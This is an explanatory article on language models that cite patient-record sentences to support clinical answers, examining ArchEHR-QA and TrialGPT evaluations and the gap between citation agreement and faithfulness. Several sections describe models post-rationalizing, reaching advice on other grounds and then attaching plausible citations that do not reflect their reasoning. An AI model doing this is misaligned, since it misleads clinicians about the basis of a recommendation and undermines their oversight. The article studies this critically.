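# Language models that cite patient records to support clinical decisions, and whether the cited evidence drives the decision

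## What a citation to a patient record claims and how it can be tested

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a patient's hospital notes and answer a clinician's questions about them. Developers often have the model attach a record citation to each statement, which points to the sentence, quotation or test value in the patient's record that is meant to justify it. A clinician may assume that the cited text exists, that it supports the statement, that a colleague would have chosen the same text, and that the model made the statement because of that text. These assumptions can fail separately, and the last is by far the hardest to check.

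### Why models cite the record

A patient record, or electronic health record (EHR), is the digital version of the paper chart. It typically contains diagnoses and past illnesses, medications, allergies, vital signs, test results, radiology images, and clinicians' progress notes, according to *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits*, a reference page from ONC, the US government office for health information technology. One record can combine material from several clinics, laboratories and pharmacies over many years. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) describes clinicians who read these records as facing information overload, which adds to their mental burden and delays care.

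Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician timely information about a particular patient. ONC's *Clinical Decision Support* lists alerts, reminders, diagnostic aids and summaries of patient data among its forms, so the term covers both a model that only summarizes a chart and one that recommends withholding a drug.

Duke University's health system runs Scout, a tool that answers questions about a single patient's record and attaches citations to every claim. Clicking a citation opens a card with the source note or data point. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment. Duke made it available to 8,306 eligible accounts on July 9, 2026. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) counted 80,465 tasks from 2,635 users over the eleven months to early August, which included an earlier trial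 and limited launch.

The practical case for citations is that they make checking easier. A doctor who has just seen a patient can check a summary of the visit against memory. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) point out in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* that a doctor who knows the patient only from the summary has no such memory, and may be unable to tell a rare but true detail from a model's error. Citing a whole document helps only a little, because the doctor still has to search a note of several pages for the relevant line, which is why there is interest in citing single sentences.

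American regulation supplies another reason. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains four statutory criteria that decision support software must meet to fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. One criterion concerns whether clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Among other things, the guidance recommends that developers identify the medical information the software takes as input and show the clinician relevant facts about the patient. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on suggestions from automated systems, which can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice or fail to act because no prompt appeared. Record citations are one way to show the basis of a recommendation, and developers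 may choose others.

### How a model cites a numbered note

Take a short note, invented for illustration:

1. Takes warfarin for atrial fibrillation.
2. INR 4.8 on admission.
3. Repeat INR 4.6 this morning.
4. No active bleeding.
5. Pharmacist advises withholding tonight's warfarin.
6. Walks with a stick.

Warfarin slows blood clotting. Doctors prescribe it in atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, because clots can form in the heart and cause a stroke. The INR (international normalized ratio) is a standardized measure of how long blood takes to clot. It is normally about 1, and doctors usually aim for 2 to 3 in a patient on warfarin for atrial fibrillation. At 4.8, the blood clots too slowly and the risk of bleeding goes up. Withholding a dose lets the INR fall.

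Suppose a clinician asks whether the patient should have tonight's dose. Software splits the note into sentences, numbers them as above, and gives the model the numbered text and the question. The model is instructed to put, after each sentence of its answer, the numbers of the note sentences that support it. A program then extracts those numbers and links each one to its sentence in the note.

*A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) presents ArchEHR-QA, which uses this format and pairs patients' questions with excerpts from real, de-identified hospital notes. In one example, the question is why a man had emergency surgery on his aorta. The sample answer is that his aneurysm, a bulge in the artery, had ruptured, and it cites sentences 1 and 2 of the excerpt. Early prompts sometimes produced answers with no citations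 or with the wrong layout, so the researchers had a program report these errors to the model and ask again, up to five times. Some citations were therefore added to meet a format rule.

The order of the steps also differs between systems, and it limits what a citation can reveal. Soni and Demner-Fushman compared three arrangements:

- The model writes the answer and the citations together.
- The model writes the answer, and a later prompt asks it to add citations.
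- A filter picks out sentences that resemble the question, and the model answers from those alone.

If a model adds citations after finishing its answer, adding them cannot have shaped the answer. The cited sentences may still have influenced it, because the model was given the whole note. If a filter removes sentences from the note before the model answers, the answer cannot draw on those sentences, but it can still draw on what the model learned in training.

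Some tasks require no written answer. *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a subtask of *ArchEHR-QA 2026*, a competition built on the dataset, in which a system returns only the numbers of the smallest set of sentences that supports an answer. Other systems cite by copying words from the source, which software can then search for the same string. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examines this form of citation for clinical claims.

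Another method uses separate software, rather than the model that wrote the text, to choose the cited sentence. Parambath and colleagues built an interface in which clicking any sentence of a summary opens the original note and highlights one sentence in it. Their software recorded which note each summary sentence came from. It then turned every sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning and chose the note sentence with the highest cosine similarity to the summary sentence, a measure of how closely two such lists align. It classed matches scoring 0.70 or above as "verified". The team set that threshold through clinical review of the matches and did not validate it statistically. Similarity is also a rough guide to whether one sentence supports another, since "INR 4.8" and "INR 1.8" differ by a single character but require opposite decisions.

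### Four questions about one citation

Checking that the cited text exists is the easiest test. The warfarin note has six sentences, so a one-line program can flag a citation to sentence 9 as an error. A text search can check whether a quotation appears in the note. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) applied the same kind of check outside the patient record. It looked up model-generated reference numbers in PubMed, the US index of medical literature, to see whether they belonged to real publications. A real reference can still be the wrong one, so the study then used another language model to judge whether the cited abstracts supported or contradicted a sample of 200 claims.

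Support means that the cited text, read alone, justifies the statement attached to it. Sentence 6 of the warfarin note exists, but it could not justify a decision about warfarin. Sentence 2 supports the statement "the INR was 4.8 on admission". Sentences 2 and 3 support the advice to withhold the dose only for a reader who knows that 4.8 is too high, whereas sentence 5 contains the advice outright, so a strict checker might prefer it. A supported statement can still be false, for example if a nurse typed 4.8 instead of 1.8.

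One way to test a citation is to check whether a clinician would have cited the same text. Researchers ask experts to mark the right sentences in advance, and a program compares the model's citations with these marked sentences, called the gold annotation. The usual score is citation F1, a single figure that penalizes both wrong and missing sentences. In the invented case, the expert marks sentences 1, 2 and 3, which give the drug, the reason for it and the two high readings. A model that cites only sentence 2, which is real and relevant, loses marks for omitting the other two. Citing only sentence 5 scores zero, even though that sentence supports the model's advice more directly than anything else in the note.

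The remaining question is whether the model relied on what it cited. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and gives them to a model along with a question. They define a citation as faithful if the cited document was among those the model received, supports the statement it is cited for, and had a causal effect on that statement. The causal condition concerns reliance, and it can fail even when the other two hold.

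Wallat and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and answers "Berlin", citing a document that contains this fact. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then searched for a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalization. The answer and citation are identical in both cases. For the same reason, they consider citations unfaithful by design when a separate search adds them after the answer, and they see no guarantee of faithfulness even when a model writes its citations along with the answer.

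Wallat and colleagues use "correctness" to mean that the cited text supports the statement, and note that other researchers call this "answer faithfulness". A paper that reports a high faithfulness score may therefore have measured only this support.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

The difference between what a clinician would cite and what the model used is an example of a general distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. They credit the terms to earlier work and criticize researchers for measuring one property while claiming the other. Agreement with a gold annotation is narrower than plausibility, since a clinician may find a set of sentences convincing without having chosen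 it, but it also depends on human judgment and doesn't show how the model reasoned.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning, and if they understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation. Answer keys written by experts have a similar problem, because they record what a model should have used, while a faithful explanation must show what it did use, even when the model is wrong. Suppose a model reads the warfarin note and wrongly advises giving the dose because the patient is not bleeding. The faithful citation is sentence 4, which would score zero against an answer key of sentences 1, 2 and 3 even though it shows the clinician where the model went wrong.

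The opposite case, in which a model cites the same sentences as the expert without having used them, is more worrying. Suppose models A and B both advise withholding tonight's warfarin and cite sentences 1, 2 and 3. Model A reached its advice from the diagnosis and the two INR values. Model B copied the pharmacist's advice in sentence 5, then attached the sentences that usually accompany such advice. The cited sentences exist, support the advice equally well for both models, and match the expert's perfectly, so measuring agreement can't distinguish A from B. Changing the answer key wouldn't help, because if the expert had also marked sentence 5, both models would lose the same marks for omitting it.

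How a model arrived at its answer matters more for a recommendation than for a statement of fact, even when the recommendation is right and the clinician can check the INR values. If the answer is "the INR was 4.8" and the cited sentence confirms it, how the model got the number matters little to the clinician. But the clinician may count a recommendation as a separate opinion. Someone who reads the pharmacist's advice and then Model B's, apparently drawn from the laboratory values, will think that two assessments agree when there has been only one.

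Model B's citations are also a poor guide to how it will handle the next patient, who may have the same INR but no pharmacist's entry yet. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) makes this argument about clinical decision support, using the example of a medical student who has memorized that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student does well in exams but fails when the answer depends on a subtle finding in the heart tracing. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the person who acts on it believes it shows the model's reasoning.

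They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a critic can always find an input on which the two differ. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and particular inputs. A real system might base its output on both the INR values and the pharmacist's advice, and so fall between A and B. To find out where, researchers have to change the note and see how the output changes. A deletion test, for instance, removes a sentence and runs the model again.

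## ArchEHR-QA: scoring cited note sentences against clinicians' labels

ArchEHR-QA, the dataset of patients' questions and numbered hospital notes, has 134 cases with gold annotations. Two public competitions have used it to compare systems. The scores are moderate and depend heavily on how the experts distinguished sentences that an answer needs from those that only help.

### Patients' questions matched to hospital notes

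Soni and Demner-Fushman found no public dataset that paired patients' questions with their records, so they combined two sources. The questions come from HealthCareMagic, a website where people ask doctors for advice. The notes are discharge summaries, which hospitals write when a patient leaves. They come from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two research databases of de-identified records. Of the 134 cases, 104 use intensive care notes and 30 use emergency department notes.

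To match forum posts with notes, the researchers chose posts that mentioned a hospital admission, an emergency room or intensive care. A search program listed ten candidate notes for each post, and the researchers read them and kept only those that could answer the question. They then edited the post to fit the note, for example by changing "mother" to "father", without altering what the writer wanted to know. The person asking and the patient in the note are therefore different people, although the question and the note agree on the main facts.

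Annotators wrote a short version of each question, as a clinician would understand it, and labeled each sentence of the note essential, supplementary or not relevant. Essential sentences are necessary for answering the question, and supplementary ones add support or context. The annotators cut paragraphs with nothing relevant, which left excerpts of about 26 sentences on average, with 6.6 essential, 5.2 supplementary and 14 not relevant. Clinicians also wrote a reference answer of about 75 words for each case, and each answer had to cite every essential sentence.

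Under the annotation guidelines, if several sentences contain the same critical information, annotators should label all of them essential. A model that cites only one of two such sentences therefore loses marks for omitting the other, even though the cited sentence gives a clinician the same critical information.

The task resembles clinical decision support, but its answers mostly explain care already given, whereas decision support often concerns what to do next. Published examples ask why doctors gave a patient antibiotics, whether a patient is getting treatment for swelling, and what recovery to expect after surgery. The researchers hope these systems will help clinicians draft replies to patients' messages. A clinician would then still read each answer and could check its citations.

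### How often reviewers changed the labels

Soni and Demner-Fushman labeled the sentences and then had the labels reviewed twice. In the first round, licensed clinicians kept 2,653 of the 3,450 labels. In the second, Demner-Fushman, who is a physician, checked the clinicians' version and kept 2,874. The paper reports these as 77.1% and 84.7%, but the counts give 76.9% and 83.3%. The numbers of changed labels, 797 and 576, match the counts exactly, so the percentages are probably wrong.

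The most common change in both rounds was from essential to supplementary. Reviewers made it 318 times in the first round and 323 times in the second, which is a lot given that the final dataset has roughly 885 essential sentences. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether relevant sentences were necessary to the answer, although the clinicians also changed 212 labels from essential to not relevant.

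Two people labeling the notes independently would probably have agreed less, because each reviewer decided whether to change an existing label, and accepting a label takes less effort than replacing it. Every sentence also started with the label "not relevant", and more than half ended with it, so annotators could agree on many sentences by leaving the default unchanged. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, but it requires two separate sets of labels, and the paper gives only raw agreement rates.

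### Strict and lenient scores for one answer

Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering*, print a case that is small enough to score by hand. A patient had sludge in the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. A doctor advised ERCP, a procedure that reaches the duct with a flexible tube passed through the mouth. The patient asked whether medication could have flushed the sludge out instead. The eight sentences of the note record, in outline:

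1. In a first ERCP, doctors placed a stent (a small tube) to drain a duct blocked by stones and sludge. *Essential.*
2. They left the stones in place because the patient's INR was too high. *Supplementary.*
3. Pus was draining from the duct, and they recommended at least a week of an intravenous antibiotic. *Not relevant.*
4. They stopped another antibiotic. *Not relevant.*
5. Liver tests kept getting worse, so the patient returned for a second ERCP. *Essential.*
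6. Stones and sludge had blocked the stent. *Essential.*
7. The INR was now normal, and doctors removed the stones and the stent. *Essential.*
8. A final X-ray of the duct found no remaining blockage. *Supplementary.*

A sample answer cites sentences 1, 3, 7 and 8. Its precision is the share of those four sentences that are right, and its recall is the share of all the right sentences that it cites. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. The strict version counts only essential sentences as right, while the lenient version also counts supplementary ones.

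| Version | Right sentences | Right and cited | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 7 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lenient | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 7, 8 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0.60 |

Changing a single label can noticeably change these figures. If a reviewer had moved sentence 5 from essential to supplementary, as reviewers often did, the same answer would have a strict F1 of 0.57. The label on sentence 3 is also debatable. The patient asked about medication, and the sample answer cites this sentence for its claim that the antibiotic treated the infection but could not clear the sludge. The sentence supports only the first half of that claim. Labeling it supplementary would raise the lenient F1 from 0.60 to 0.73.

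The lenient score can be lower than the strict score, because under the lenient rule a system loses marks for each supplementary sentence it leaves out. In its best run, Meta's Llama 4 had a strict F1 of 51.8% and a lenient F1 of 49.4%. Its precision rose from 56.9% to 79.1% under the lenient rule, but its recall fell from 47.6% to 35.9%.

To score a system, the organizers add up its right, wrong and missing citations across all the notes and compute one F1 from the totals. This is called micro-averaging, and it gives more weight to notes with many essential sentences. It also makes it easy to work out the score of a program that cites every sentence. About a quarter of the sentences in the 2025 test notes are essential, so such a program would have perfect recall and a precision of about 25%, for a strict F1 of roughly 40%. Its lenient F1 would be about 64%. These figures are a useful floor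 when reading the results.

Soni and Demner-Fushman call the citation score "factuality". It measures agreement with clinicians about which sentences to cite, so an answer can score perfectly and still contain a false statement. In one case, the question is why an 88-year-old woman received antibiotics after a head injury. Llama 4 answered that she had pneumonia, "as shown by a chest x-ray that indicated low oxygen levels", and cited sentences 5 and 6, exactly the two essential sentences. X-rays cannot measure oxygen, and according to the note, doctors ordered this one because her oxygen was low.

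The score also doesn't depend on which statement each citation is attached to. It compares the set of sentences cited anywhere in the answer with the set in the gold annotation. If the ERCP answer had cited sentence 3 for its statement about the stent and sentence 1 for the one about the antibiotic, a clinician checking either citation would have found the wrong text, but F1 would have been the same.

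### Answering before citing

Soni and Demner-Fushman used 100 of the cases to compare the three arrangements in which a model can answer and cite. They tested Llama 3.3, Llama 4 and Mixtral, three older models that a hospital could run on its own computers. The figures are strict F1 scores, in percent:

| Order | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and citations together | 43.7 | 50.0 | 42.4 |
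| Answer first, citations added later | 47.7 | 51.8 | 47.7 |
| Evidence first, answer from filtered sentences | 40.6 | 42.2 | 42.2 |

Answer-first prompting was best for all three models. It beat writing the answer and citations together by more than 5 points for Mixtral and 4 points for Llama 3.3, but by only 1.8 points for Llama 4, which is not much on 100 cases. The gains came from recall. Mixtral found 45.9% of the essential sentences when it added citations in a separate step, compared with 33.3% when it cited as it wrote, while its precision fell from 58.2% to 49.7%. Models seem to cite more sentences when they have only citations to produce.

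Citations added in a separate step after the answer cannot have shaped it, and F1 would be the same if the model had chosen them to justify an answer it reached on other grounds. The comparison does show that a designer who tunes a system for citation F1 has a reason to choose an order in which citing does not influence the answer.

The same experiment included a much simpler program, which measured how similar each note sentence was to the question, then copied out and cited the most similar ones until it reached the word limit. Its answers certainly came from the cited sentences, since they consisted of nothing else. Its strict F1 was 46.2%, higher than Llama 3.3 and Mixtral scored when they answered and cited together. But all three models scored higher than the program when they answered first, even though they may not have relied on the sentences they cited.

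The evidence-first results are poor, only slightly above the score for citing every sentence, but they are a weak test of the general idea of choosing evidence before answering. The filter used the same kind of similarity measure, and no language model judged what the question required. The model couldn't cite any essential sentence that the filter dropped, and recall was between 29% and 33%. A better filter might have reversed the ranking.

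### The 2025 competition

Most teams in the first competition, held in 2025, tried to build a better filter for the note's sentences. According to Soni and colleagues, 29 teams submitted 75 systems. Of the 24 teams that described their work, 20 used a two-stage pipeline that selected sentences from the note and then wrote an answer. Five teams assigned citations in a separate step, and eight had a step that rewrote the answer. The teams received 20 labeled cases for development, and the organizers tested their systems on 100 others.

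LAMAR, the team with the highest final score, used one language model to invent worked examples for the prompt of a second model, which picked the relevant sentences. The system then wrote its answer from those sentences. It cited 72.0% of the essential sentences (recall), and 49.6% of its citations were to essential sentences (precision), giving a strict F1 of 58.8%. Two other teams were close behind, unibuc-sd at 58.4% and FK at 57.3%.

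It is hard to say how far 58.8% falls short of a clinician's score because the dataset paper reports how many labels reviewers kept, not the F1 a second clinician would get by citing sentences for the same questions. TrialGPT, which matches patients to clinical trials, has a higher F1 against experts on its own task, perhaps partly because ArchEHR-QA's questions are open-ended. On the lenient score, only five of the 24 teams beat the roughly 64% that a program would get by citing every sentence.

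The organizers first scored the systems with preliminary labels, and then scored the same submissions again after the experts had reconciled their disagreements. The citations had not changed, so any movement in citation F1 came from the labels. It was large, as the strict scores of four systems show (preliminary, then final, in percent):

| System | Precision | Recall | Strict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
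| ArgHiTZ | 55.8 → 38.0 | 65.9 → 73.6 | 60.5 → 50.1 |
| LAMAR | 60.6 → 49.6 | 53.6 → 72.0 | 56.9 → 58.8 |
| FK | 66.7 → 59.1 | 38.2 → 55.6 | 48.6 → 57.3 |
| Organizers' baseline | 71.6 → 65.3 | 21.9 → 32.8 | 33.6 → 43.7 |

ArgHiTZ had the best strict F1 on the preliminary labels but ranked twelfth on the final ones. In all four rows precision fell and recall rose, as would happen if the experts had marked fewer sentences as essential. Some citations would no longer count as correct, and there would be fewer correct sentences to find. Systems that cited many sentences, such as ArgHiTZ, lost more precision than they gained in recall. FK and the baseline, a Llama 3.3 model that generated its answer and citations together, cited few sentences and gained more recall than they lost in precision.

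ArgHiTZ's lenient F1, however, rose from 62.1% to 66.3% on the final labels, and its lenient precision also rose. The experts had apparently relabeled many essential sentences as supplementary, so they still considered them useful. A system can therefore lose ten points without any change to its output, because experts reconsidered whether certain helpful sentences were also necessary. The 0.4-point gap between LAMAR and unibuc-sd means very little by comparison.

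At the same time, the organizers changed how they scored the wording of answers, which separately affected the overall ranking. The overall score is the average of strict citation F1 and a "relevance" score, which compares the answer's wording with a reference text. The reference text was made up of note excerpts and the questions in the preliminary round, and was a clinician's answer in the final round. DMIS Lab fell from first place to nineteenth as its overall score dropped from 53.7% to 34.1%. Its citation F1 fell from 58.6% to 52.8%, which accounts for 2.9 points of the drop. The other 16.7 points came from its relevance score, which fell from 48.8% to 15.4% when the reference text changed. The new labels that explain ArgHiTZ's lost points on citations therefore don't explain most of DMIS Lab's drop.

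### Citation scores and the use of evidence

In most of these pipelines, one stage selects the sentences to cite and another writes the answer. The writing stage may not use a selected sentence, which can still appear as a citation. A good F1 might therefore reflect good selection and show little about the answer.

In *Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026) found some support for this concern. They collected 2,800 answers from 28 systems, including the 24 described competition entries and four of their own baselines. Three medical students rated each answer on whether it addressed the question, whether it used the evidence in the note, and whether any general medical knowledge was sound. The researchers ranked the systems by these ratings and by each automatic score, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when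 two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

The ranking by citation F1 agreed only moderately with the students' ranking on use of evidence, with a tau between 0.33 and 0.39 depending on how the researchers combined the ratings. For citation precision alone, tau was at most 0.16. SARI, a measure of word overlap, agreed more closely with the students' ranking when it compared each answer with the essential sentences and the question, with a tau of 0.55 to 0.66. Soni and Demner-Fushman suggest that citation F1 mainly reflects the selection stage, while word overlap reflects whether the evidence reached the text of the answer. They caution against equating a high citation F1 with effective use of evidence.

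The students' ratings are a loose standard, however, because an answer counted as using the evidence if at least one of its statements followed from the note. 88.3% of answers received that rating from a majority of students. All three students agreed on 66% of answers, but agreement corrected for chance was low, with a Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for three or more raters) of 0.22. The researchers point out that kappa can be low when most items get the same rating.

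In this study, "uses evidence" means only that the note supports what the answer states. The study therefore shows that one system can do better than another on citation agreement and worse on support for its answers, but it does not show whether any system relied on what it cited.

### The 2026 competition

The organizers ran a second competition in 2026 and presented an overview of it in May at CL4Health (2026), a workshop on language processing for patients. This time they divided the work into four subtasks:

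- **Question interpretation:** rewrite the patient's question as a clinician would put it, in at most 15 words.
- **Evidence identification:** return the smallest set of note sentences that supports an answer.
- **Answer generation:** write an answer of at most 75 words, using only the note.
- **Answer-evidence alignment:** link each sentence of an answer that a clinician has written to the note sentences that support it.

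Teams again had 20 cases for development. *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes two test sets, one of 100 cases and a new one of 47. The alignment subtask used both sets, and the other subtasks used only the new one. Splitting the task into subtasks allows evidence selection to be scored separately, without an answer. It also addresses misplaced citations, because the alignment score counts links between particular answer sentences and particular note sentences, so a correct note sentence attached to the wrong statement now counts as an error.

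A team from the University of Illinois Chicago came third in evidence identification with a strict F1 of 62.9%, so two teams scored higher. The figure is not directly comparable with LAMAR's 58.8% from the year before, because the notes were different and the 2025 systems had to produce citations and an answer together. Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, describe an answer-first method that used GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, two of OpenAI's models:

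1. The model reads the whole note and writes one or more candidate answers with citations.
2. It reads the note again alongside these candidates and labels each note sentence essential, supplementary or not relevant.
3. It writes the final answer, with instructions to use only the essential sentences and, optionally, the supplementary ones.

The team ran this procedure in seven configurations and kept a sentence if at least four labeled it essential. Voting raised strict F1 from 59.7%, the team's best single run, to 62.9%. Arvan and colleagues argue that answering first also helps, because it is easier to judge which sentences an answer relied on than to judge relevance in the abstract. Their experiments don't settle this, because other settings varied along with the method from run to run. The team attributes the gain on the test set mainly to the variety among the seven configurations.

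The model's labels may not show which sentences it relied on. The prompt tells the model to label a sentence essential only if removing it would leave the candidate answers unsupported. The model estimates this, and nobody removes the sentence and runs the model again. In the warfarin note, an answer that the INR is too high would still have support without sentence 2, because sentence 3 records another high reading, but the model might have based its answer on sentence 2 anyway.

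Alignment scores were higher. Arvan and colleagues came fifth with an F1 of 79.8%. They report that precision among the five teams on the leaderboard ranged from 82% to 88% and recall from 71% to 78%. A team with both the highest precision and the highest recall would have an F1 of about 83%, so the winning score must be between 79.8% and about 83%.

For this subtask, the Chicago team asked GPT-5.2 for the links five times and kept those that appeared in at least three responses. Requiring four would have raised precision from 83.6% to 86.0% but lowered recall from 76.3% to 72.1%. Jonker, Christiansen and colleagues, in *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, also used models without further training, because the competition supplied no training data and privacy rules restrict the use of health records.

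Alignment is probably easier than evidence identification because the system already has the clinician's answer and only has to find where each part came from. So the best citation scores in the competition come from a task in which the model does not write the answer. Its links may be accurate and useful to a reader, but the model makes no decision for them to explain.

The Chicago team's alignment prompt also shows what kind of citation scores well. It restricts citations to the note sentence that directly states the fact in question, and treats it as an error to cite anything for a conclusion that no single sentence states. This rule suits answers that mostly restate the note, but recommendations in decision support often combine several findings with medical knowledge. For example, the recommendation to withhold warfarin combines two INR readings with the safe range. A model that followed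 the rule would probably cite the pharmacist's advice and omit both readings.

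## TrialGPT: near-expert agreement on the sentences behind a trial-eligibility decision

Screening patients for clinical trials is closer to decision support than answering the questions in ArchEHR-QA, because each citation comes with a decision. Each trial has inclusion criteria, such as a diagnosis or a minimum age, and exclusion criteria, such as pregnancy, and someone has to check the patient's record against each one. *Matching Patients to Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced TrialGPT, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to make these comparisons and cites sentences from the patient's note. A journal version with the same title appeared in 2024.

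TrialGPT's citation F1 was 88.6%, about the same as the physicians' scores. The winner of the first ArchEHR-QA competition scored 58.8%, but on a different test. Several features of the TrialGPT evaluation made a high score easier to reach.

### An explanation, sentence numbers and a label

TrialGPT searches a large collection for candidate trials, judges the patient against every criterion of each candidate, and then ranks the trials. The citations come from the judging step. GPT-4 receives the note as a list of sentences, along with a description of the trial, and handles all the inclusion criteria in one request and all the exclusion criteria in another. For each criterion it writes, in this order:

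1. An explanation of how the patient relates to the criterion.
2. The numbers of the relevant sentences in the note.
3. A label. For an inclusion criterion, the options are "included", "not included", "not enough information" and "not applicable". For an exclusion criterion, "excluded" and "not excluded" replace the first two.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a later study of trial matching, includes sample output from TrialGPT running on the newer GPT-4.1. The patient is a 10-year-old boy who snores, stops breathing in his sleep and is sleepy in class. The trial recruits people with symptoms of obstructive sleep apnea, in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep. Four of the nine criteria are enough to show the format (sentence numbers start at 0):

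| Criterion | Explanation, in outline | Sentences | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has symptoms of sleep apnea | He snores, stops breathing and is sleepy in class | 0, 2 | Included |
| Has a stable medical history | The note has no information on this | None | Not enough information |
| May have a different sleep disorder | The note mentions none, and his symptoms fit apnea | 0 | Not excluded |
| Is pregnant | He is a 10-year-old boy | None | Not applicable |

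For the other five criteria, TrialGPT cited nothing and gave the label "not enough information". The label in the pregnancy row depends on the boy's age and sex, which TrialGPT must have taken from the note, but it cited no sentence for them. A reader can spot this gap without any experiment.

### An answer key from three physicians

Three physicians who co-authored the paper assessed GPT-4's output on 1,015 patient-criterion pairs from 53 patients. Jin and colleagues report a citation precision of 90.1% and a recall of 87.9%. The physicians' F1 scores ranged from 86.9% to 91.5%. TrialGPT chose the right label for 87.3% of the pairs, compared with 88.7% to 90.0% for the physicians.

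For labels, the answer key was the choice of at least two physicians, with a discussion if all three differed. For sentences it was the union of their choices, so a sentence counted as right if any one of them had marked it. The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose a trial excludes patients on warfarin whose INR is too high, and three physicians read the six-sentence warfarin note. They mark different sentences, and a model cites every sentence that any of them marked:

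| Who cites | Sentences | F1 if one physician is enough (key: 1, 2, 3) | F1 if two must agree (key: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician | 1, 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Second physician | 2, 3 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Third physician | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Model | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The model scores higher than all three physicians under the union rule but lower than all of them under the majority rule. The union rule favors a model that cites many sentences, because it gives credit for sentences that only one physician thought relevant. But it penalizes a model that cites too few, because there are more sentences to find.

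The union also complicates the comparison with experts. If Jin and colleagues scored each physician against a key that included that physician's own sentences, every physician automatically had perfect precision, and only missed sentences could lower their F1 scores. Those scores would then correspond to recall of very roughly 77% to 84%. In that case, TrialGPT found more of the union than any single physician did, but about one in ten of its citations was to a sentence that no physician had marked. A fairer comparison would leave one physician out and score both that physician and TrialGPT against the other two.

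The physicians also read and rated TrialGPT's explanation before they marked the relevant sentences and chose a label themselves. They rated the explanation correct in 87.8% of cases, partially correct in 9.7% and incorrect in 2.6%. Someone who has just read that the boy snores and is sleepy in class knows which sentences to look for, and may not look for many others. The methods section also doesn't describe any step to hide TrialGPT's sentence numbers or labels.

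The labels show a hint of this effect. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reused 1,014 of the 1,015 pairs to compare two models whose output the physicians had never seen. On a test set of 774 pairs, Qwen Flash chose the physicians' label 73% to 75% of the time and JEV 72% to 73%, well below TrialGPT's 87.3%. This evidence is weak because the gap could equally well be due to the models being less capable. Qwen Flash is an inexpensive model, and He and colleagues switched off its reasoning mode for the main comparison.

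The sentence scores also cover only the 405 of the 1,015 pairs for which at least one physician marked a sentence. For the other 610, the right response was to cite nothing, but citing an irrelevant sentence would not have lowered a model's score. These cases matter in trial matching because many decisions depend on what a note leaves out. In He and colleagues' test set, physicians labeled 243 of the 774 pairs "not enough information". An irrelevant citation beside that label could suggest to a clinician that the record addresses a question it never mentions.

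### Overlap by chance in short notes

The notes in this evaluation come from a collection of case descriptions that experts wrote as idealized medical records. They average 89 words, which is about five sentences at roughly 18 words each. The ArchEHR-QA excerpts average about 26 sentences.

With so few sentences to choose from, a program can do quite well without reading any of them. Suppose it picks sentences at random, as many as there are in the answer key. On average, the share it gets right is the number of sentences in the key divided by the number in the note. A program that cites every sentence does better still:

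| Sentences in note | Sentences in key | F1, random choice | F1, citing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 40% | 57% |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 75% |
| 26 | 2 | 8% | 14% |
| 26 | 3 | 12% | 21% |

A union of three people's choices tends to enlarge the key, which raises both baselines.

TrialGPT's 88.6% is higher than any of these figures, so it was clearly not choosing at random. A chance baseline would show how much better than chance it did. One way to correct for chance, also used in Cohen's kappa, is to subtract the chance score from the actual score and divide by the largest possible improvement on chance. If random choice scored 40%, TrialGPT achieved 81% of the possible improvement. If random choice scored 60%, it achieved about 72%. Jin and colleagues report no such baseline, and the paper gives the length of the notes only in words, so the true figure is unknown. They have released their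 annotations, which should allow someone to calculate it.

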